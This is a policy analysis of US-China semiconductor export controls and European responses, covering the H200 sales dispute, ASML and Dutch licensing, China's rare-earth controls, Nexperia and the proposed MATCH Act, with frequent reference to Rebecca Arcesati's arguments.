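China needs chips for AI applications, too. A company that adapts someone else's model avoids most of the cost of training, but every use of its product takes computing power. If AI does reach 90 per cent penetration, China will need a huge supply of chips for inference.

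### How far behind are Chinese models?

In March 2025 Chinese developers had five of the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which volunteers compare pairs of chatbots without knowing which is which. R1 was sixth. The research group Epoch AI puts Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones, according to BOFIT's August 2026 review, and four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese.

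Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months, because Washington and the American laboratories acted simultaneously in November against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). But those measures are unlikely to have affected finished models by the end of that month, so the nine-month estimate is better read as a forecast.

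Seven months is a small gap given the difference in resources. US companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did, according to a Rhodium Group estimate that BOFIT cites. Open research, efficient engineering and leaky export controls help explain why the gap is not wider. The gap measures only the quality of finished models. A chip shortage may have a greater effect on how many users a company can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run.

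### The dispute over the H200

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 set off arguments in the United States and China. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes how Huang and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the sales. They argued that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips, so the United States can earn money from it while keeping the best for itself. They also argued that sales encourage Chinese companies to build on American technology. This second argument is strong because it is expensive for companies to leave CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If the United States refuses to sell, their engineers will write for Huawei's chips and help improve its software.

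Supporters of strict denial reply that the chips can strengthen China's military as well as its companies. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

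Another argument, which Rhodium Group associates with the AI company Anthropic, is that AI may soon be able to build its own successors. If this gives the leader a decisive advantage, the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing power. Keeping Chinese customers dependent into the 2030s would matter little by comparison. Anthropic and its allies also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too.

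Arcesati's February 2026 reply deals only with dependence. She writes that self-reliance is still Beijing's top goal, even when powerful American chips are available, and sees the mix-and-match strategy as a way to pursue it. Huang and Sacks's argument depends on Chinese companies being free to buy the chips they prefer. If Beijing limits their choice, American chips can fill a gap without becoming the foundation of China's AI industry.

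Chinese commentary gives her some support. In a July 2025 interview in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, Wang and Delach found a warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. So Beijing knows about the mechanism that Huang and Sacks are counting on. Other commentators worried that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it did with the H20 in April 2025, or that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Some also favored buying, arguing that Chinese firms lacked computing power rather than ideas or talent.

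Huang's own testimony also supports her argument. He told the senators that Nvidia had considered the Chinese military unlikely to depend on American technology. If Beijing is that careful about its military, it will probably be careful about its data centres too.

Beijing's actions since February closely fit her reply. Early in the year it had authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, but the companies had not ordered them. Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reports that in May Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales to China, which Trump blamed on China's self-sufficiency strategy.

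In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Washington had licensed roughly ten companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing was therefore willing to accept perhaps a fifth of the chips the United States would sell.

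By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. Most of these numbers come from unnamed sources, but they all support the same conclusion. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips without giving a reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), so low sales after that date are weaker evidence of what Beijing wants.

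The companies' behaviour fits her reply less well. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. On the unofficial market in mainland China, the price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Huang and Sacks are right that Chinese companies still want Nvidia chips, but as Arcesati says, Beijing will not let demand alone decide what they can buy, at least for chips that need its approval to enter the country.

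### Can tighter and looser controls both help China?

In 2022 Arcesati and Hmaidi thought that tighter controls might strengthen China's self-reliance. In 2026 Arcesati wrote that Washington's relaxation of the controls "could facilitate China's path toward self-reliance". If both policies lead to the same result, the controls may not matter at all.

Both claims can be true because a chip industry needs customers and machines, and the controls affect these differently. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise win, but a ban on chipmaking machines holds the industry back. The 2022 rules covered chips and machines, while the H200 decision released only finished chips.

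Imported H200s would normally take some customers from Huawei. But SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, by one analyst's account, and Huawei cannot make enough chips for the buyers it already has. For now, the imports add to China's computing power without taking orders from Huawei. They also give China time to expand its factories while its AI companies keep up with American ones.

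Arcesati does not set out these steps herself, and they depend on conditions that could change. If SMIC's capacity grew faster than demand, or if Beijing stopped limiting imports, the H200 would compete directly with Huawei's chips, which would make the case for selling it much stronger.

The controls can still make a large difference to how quickly China gets there. Rhodium Group estimates how much computing power the United States will have for each unit available to Chinese firms. In its looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratios for 2030 are:

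| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If the 2022 forecast is right in its strongest form, strict controls account for the whole difference between slow and quick Chinese growth. The United States must then choose between looser controls with slow Chinese growth and stricter controls with quick growth. Its lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 either way. Strict controls would have to spur Chinese growth very strongly just to offset the effect of what they deny China by 2030, and until then the American lead would be larger under strict controls (12 to 1 in 2027, against 7 to 1 under looser ones).

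After 2030 the comparison could favour selling, because China would need American chips less and less if its own chip industry grew fast. These estimates come from one firm and depend heavily on its assumptions about Chinese production. Even so, someone could accept everything Arcesati and Hmaidi wrote in 2022 and still support strict controls.

China's chip output will be the best evidence on the 2022 claim. If China still can't make enough advanced chips in several years, despite large subsidies and eager buyers, the lack of machines will have mattered more than the spur. The 2026 claim would be weakened if Huawei or Cambricon lost orders when American chips came in, or if Beijing let companies use imports freely for inference. Too few licensed H200s have arrived to test this. The RTX Pro 5500 order would be a better test, because 3 million cards could replace many Huawei chips, and they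 are better suited to running models than to training them.

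## What does she think the EU and the Netherlands should do?

The Netherlands has more influence over China's chip industry than any other EU country, because ASML is Dutch. Besides its monopoly on EUV, ASML is the leading maker of immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by keeping a film of water between the lens and the silicon. SMIC needs immersion machines for its 7-nanometre chips. The Dutch government has limited what ASML may sell to China in four steps:

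- 2019: It let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse.
- 2023: It began to require licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines.
- 2024: It added two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.
- 2025: It added certain machines for measuring and inspecting chips.

The 2024 step changed less than it seemed to. As van Gerven (2024) explains in *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*, the US was already restricting both models on its own, and the new rule meant that ASML applied to the Dutch government for its licences instead. China still condemned the rule as the result of American coercion.

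ASML has more to lose in China now than when the United States began its campaign. China accounted for 15 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2021, according to Arcesati and Hmaidi, and nearly a third by 2025, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese factories probably bought many older machines while they still could.

In October 2022 Arcesati and Hmaidi expected allied governments in Europe and East Asia to face a hard choice between aligning with Washington and letting their companies sell to both sides. The Biden administration had tried to coordinate its controls with Brussels, The Hague, Tokyo, Taipei and Seoul, and acted alone when those governments did not agree. Arcesati and Hmaidi thought Europe might be tempted to sell to both sides, but they did not recommend either course. The Dutch have since done some of each, controlling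 the machines that matter most for advanced chips and letting ASML sell China the rest.

### Judging the risks independently

Arcesati took a clearer position in *To stand up to US pressure*, a June 2024 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. She objects less to the Dutch controls than to how the government decided on them. The United States had reportedly shown Dutch officials a classified report to convince them to act on ASML. She argues that as long as Europe relies on Washington for information about China's chips, AI and quantum technology, it will react to American demands instead of making its own decisions.

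European law makes this lack of knowledge more serious. The EU had no equivalent of the US Entity List. A government could generally restrict a product that was not on a control list only if it believed the product might help to make weapons of mass destruction or have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China is non-binding, and each government interprets it as it likes. Officials who want to stop the sale of a new technology therefore need to know what it can do and who in China is using it.

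Some governments know much more than others, so Arcesati wants them to pool their expertise. French restrictions on exports of quantum technology do little good, she writes, if China can use German equipment to build chips for quantum computers. She thinks intelligence services need help with this work from scientists, engineers, companies and think tanks. She suggests an EU office for technology assessment. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, already has experts on China and export controls, and could take on the job if it had more resources and a mandate to monitor Chinese technology.

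This advice is about how to decide and leaves open which machines ASML should sell. Europe could study the evidence and reach the same conclusion as Washington. An EU office could ask ASML's engineers what their machines can do, but finding out which Chinese factories supply the army would take intelligence work, and Arcesati notes that China has become more secretive about its research. Even an excellent assessment would not stop Washington from applying its own rules to ASML.

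In September 2025 the Commission dealt with part of the problem by adding quantum computers, advanced chips and more chipmaking equipment to the EU's dual-use list. The changes took effect that November. Until then Spain and France, among others, had relied on national lists for some of these technologies. A common list makes it harder for China to buy from one member state what another refuses to sell. But national governments still decide on each licence, so one country could approve an application that another would reject.

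### China's controls and Europe's answer

Europe also has to deal with Chinese export controls, which Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi examined in *Keeping value chains at home* (2024). Besides a conventional regime for dual-use items, China has a catalogue of civilian technologies that it wants to keep at home. For example, it bans the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets but still sells the magnets. When China began to require licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, its exports of the unwrought metals to the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stopped completely, while sales to other rich countries largely recovered. (In March 2024 Arcesati had thought the controls were aimed chiefly at American companies.) Beijing has also held back, dropping a planned ban on some solar technology after Chinese companies and experts pointed out that foreign competitors were already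 restarting production. Arcesati and colleagues advise European governments to track the technologies in which China leads, ask companies in confidence how Chinese officials handle their licences, and share what they learn so that Beijing can't play them off against each other.

In October 2025 China went much further, claiming control over potentially any product in the world that contains Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, or was made with related Chinese technology. Arcesati opposes responding by restricting more European high technology and offering to lift the limits in return for rare earths, because this would draw Europe into the cycle of retaliation between Washington and Beijing. She also doubts that it would work, since member states have struggled to coordinate their controls even against Russia.

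She also opposes loosening existing controls to please Beijing, which said that summer it hoped the EU would ease its restrictions. China probably wanted ASML's DUV machines above all. US rules would hinder such a concession, and she thinks giving up a genuine security interest for economic relief would set a dangerous precedent.

Her two objections have a common basis. A government that restricts a sale for security reasons should keep the restriction as long as the danger lasts. A government that uses the restriction as a bargaining chip has to be willing to lift it, and the other side then has a reason to start new disputes to win more concessions.

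Arcesati sees room for tighter licensing on security grounds. Xi's policy of integrating the civilian and military economies makes it hard to know who will end up using European technology. China is also, in her words, "the main enabler of Russia's war in Ukraine", and sent Russia more than $4 billion worth of particularly sensitive dual-use goods in 2024.

#### How many licences does Europe refuse?

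Her evidence that Europe licenses too freely is weaker. She cites Commission data showing that governments refused licences for only 0.03 per cent of the EU's global exports in 2022, and infers that even a cautious government like Germany's almost certainly approves many more licences than it denies.

The percentage is tiny partly because most European exports need no licence. A true refusal rate would compare refusals only with the exports that governments had to decide on. If they approved licences for 2 per cent of all exports, the refusal rate would be 0.03 ÷ 2.03, or about 1.5 per cent. If they approved only 0.5 per cent, it would be nearly 6 per cent.

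Arcesati does not give the share approved, but it can be roughly checked using her figures for France. The EU exported goods worth about €2.6 trillion in 2022, so the 0.03 per cent refused was worth roughly €0.8 billion. French approvals for China doubled in value between 2022 and 2024, to around 16 per cent of French exports to China. Those exports are about €24 billion a year, so the approvals were worth about €3.8 billion in 2024 and perhaps €1.9 billion in 2022. By this estimate, France alone approved more than twice as much for China in 2022 as the whole EU refused worldwide.

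Arcesati is very likely right that approvals far exceed refusals. But we can't infer from this how often governments refuse sales to China, because worldwide figures include many routine licences for friendly countries. They also leave out sales that companies give up on before applying. German approvals for China fell steadily from 2021 to 2024, which she reads as a sign of caution. This decline also makes it harder to generalise from France.

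#### Using the European market instead

Arcesati would prefer the EU to threaten China's access to European customers. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law, allows trade and investment countermeasures against a country that puts economic pressure on the EU or its members. Of these, she favours duties, quotas and import licences, because Brussels has strong powers over imports, while national governments control export licences. China's growth also depends heavily on exports. She thinks action against Chinese investment might be harder, but could persuade Beijing to release civilian technology, such as battery inputs.

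The instrument also permits export controls, but the EU is supposed to lift its countermeasures once the other country has repaired the damage. Arcesati worries that Beijing would then demand European dual-use technology in exchange for rare earths.

She admits that her plan needs more political courage than the EU has usually shown. A qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has taken place, and by October 2025 they had never done so. Duties would also raise costs for European companies that rely on Chinese goods, and China could respond by withholding even more.

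In November 2025 Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies, and Beijing suspended its October rare-earth rules for everyone, including Europeans. This counts against her argument, because trading controls for controls had worked within weeks. But Washington had to suspend a rule that it had justified on grounds of national security, which is the drawback Arcesati warned about, and both sides can bring their rules back.

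### What Nexperia adds

The same US rule played a part in a Dutch crisis over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips carmakers use in huge numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the rule on affiliates extended the American restrictions to Nexperia at the end of September 2025. The day after the rule appeared, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions by Nexperia's management because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70 per cent of its chips.

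Carmakers soon ran short of chips. China eased its ban in November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

Arcesati published her October comment during this dispute but did not mention Nexperia. The Nexperia case supports the advice she and her co-authors gave in 2024, to learn from companies where China could hurt them. A government that understood how much of its packaging Nexperia did in China could at least have prepared carmakers for a cut-off.

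Nexperia is a harder case for the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Commission may take about four months just to examine whether a country is using coercion, but carmakers had only weeks. The threat of duties might deter the next ban, but Europe needs stocks and other suppliers to get through one that has already begun.

In March 2024 Arcesati called for alternative sources of raw materials. She also suggested that Europe follow China's example by finding out where China relies on Europe and its partners. This is difficult to reconcile with her later opposition to bargaining with high-tech controls. ASML's machines are probably the best example of Chinese dependence on Europe, and that dependence deters Beijing only if it believes Europe might stop selling them. Her position is consistent if this leverage is a last resort, but she doesn't say when Europe should use it.

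### A European AI stack and Europe's ties with China

Europe depends mainly on the United States for AI chips and cloud computing. Some Europeans therefore want a "EuroStack", a European supply of the technology from chips to applications. Chang and colleagues advise against trying to build everything, based on their July 2025 study of China. China accepts a lot of waste to pursue its strategic goals, and has still struggled for years to make competitive AI chips.

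Chang and colleagues want Europe to build on its existing positions in the chip supply chain and on its industrial data. A manufacturer could use such data to adapt a small AI model to a specialised task, where small models often do better than large general ones. They think Europe's lack of data infrastructure "probably deserves its most urgent attention", and call for reforms to attract and keep skilled people.

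Arcesati wants Europe to decide whether to use Chinese AI at all. She thinks European privacy and AI regulators should take into account that Chinese developers have to obey the Communist Party's demands on security and censorship. She considers Huawei's chips a poor way to escape dependence on Nvidia, because using them may carry security risks or even breach US export controls.

The advice is financially sensible. Small models need fewer chips, but Europe would still buy most of them from American companies, and Chang and colleagues themselves warn that this could expose it to shortages or coercion. The report sets priorities without estimating their costs, so it is hard to judge how much independence Europe would gain for a given sum.

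Europe also has ties to Chinese AI that rules on selling goods barely cover. In her 2024 brief, Arcesati cited joint MERICS research showing that European investors took part in 81 of 2,165 investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2017 and 2022, or 3.7 per cent. Their share rose from 2.3 per cent in 2017 to 5.7 per cent in 2022. American investors took part in 17 per cent of such deals between 2015 and 2021, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

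These figures are numbers of deals, so a small stake counts as much as a large one. Arcesati thinks the money itself matters little to China, whose AI companies raise most of their capital at home. European investors can also bring management experience and introductions to foreign companies, which are harder for China to replace. Chinese investment in European AI companies was still limited, though Lenovo was the sole investor in one funding round for a German start-up that develops language models.

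Research ties were stronger, with Britain, Germany and France among China's main partners in AI research. Chinese co-authors were more likely to start a collaboration, and the Chinese government funded 60 per cent of the joint papers that disclosed their funding. That figure could overstate Beijing's part, because Chinese researchers may list their grants more often. In 2024 Arcesati saw little willingness in Europe to impose radical limits on such work. She recommends that US allies weigh their ties with China carefully, which again requires the expertise she wanted the EU to build.

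### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, which would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* that the bill would ban all exports of immersion DUV machines to China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk.

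There is a serious case for Dutch alignment. China's production of AI chips is limited most by a lack of manufacturing capacity, which more immersion machines would help relieve. Machines already in China need maintenance, so limits on servicing could reduce existing factories' output as well as slow their expansion. The bill's Senate sponsors also want to "level the global playing field" for American companies, which lose business if foreign competitors are allowed to sell products that they are not.

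The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington's method. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that measures reaching beyond US borders are "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in Washington in June that the Netherlands shared American concerns about military users but did not want "cooperation by force". On the same trip, he formally brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains. So the Dutch are willing to work with Washington on China, as long as they keep control of their own licences.

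ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. ASML has billions at stake, but Arcesati and Hmaidi made a similar prediction about the 2022 controls. Limiting sales would probably speed up that development only modestly now, because China is already trying to replace foreign machines as fast as it can.

Arcesati's 2024 article predates the bill by almost two years. It supports the Dutch position on who should decide, but doesn't settle whether a full ban is wise. Immersion machines make both 7-nanometre AI chips and ordinary chips for cars and household appliances. European experts could defend a narrower rule if they could tell which Chinese factories were dangerous. Otherwise, her 2025 warning about hidden military users would be an argument for the ban. Either way, 150 days would be far too short to set up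 the EU office she proposed.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument applies to any foreign country, so the EU could at least consider using it against the United States, although Arcesati has proposed it only against China in the texts discussed here. The Dutch have so far relied on persuasion and European support. On 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten stood beside President Macron in Paris and called the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the lead Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

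They may be too late. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It was still unclear whether the final text would include the MATCH Act. The next day Jetten announced that he would appeal to Congress directly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).
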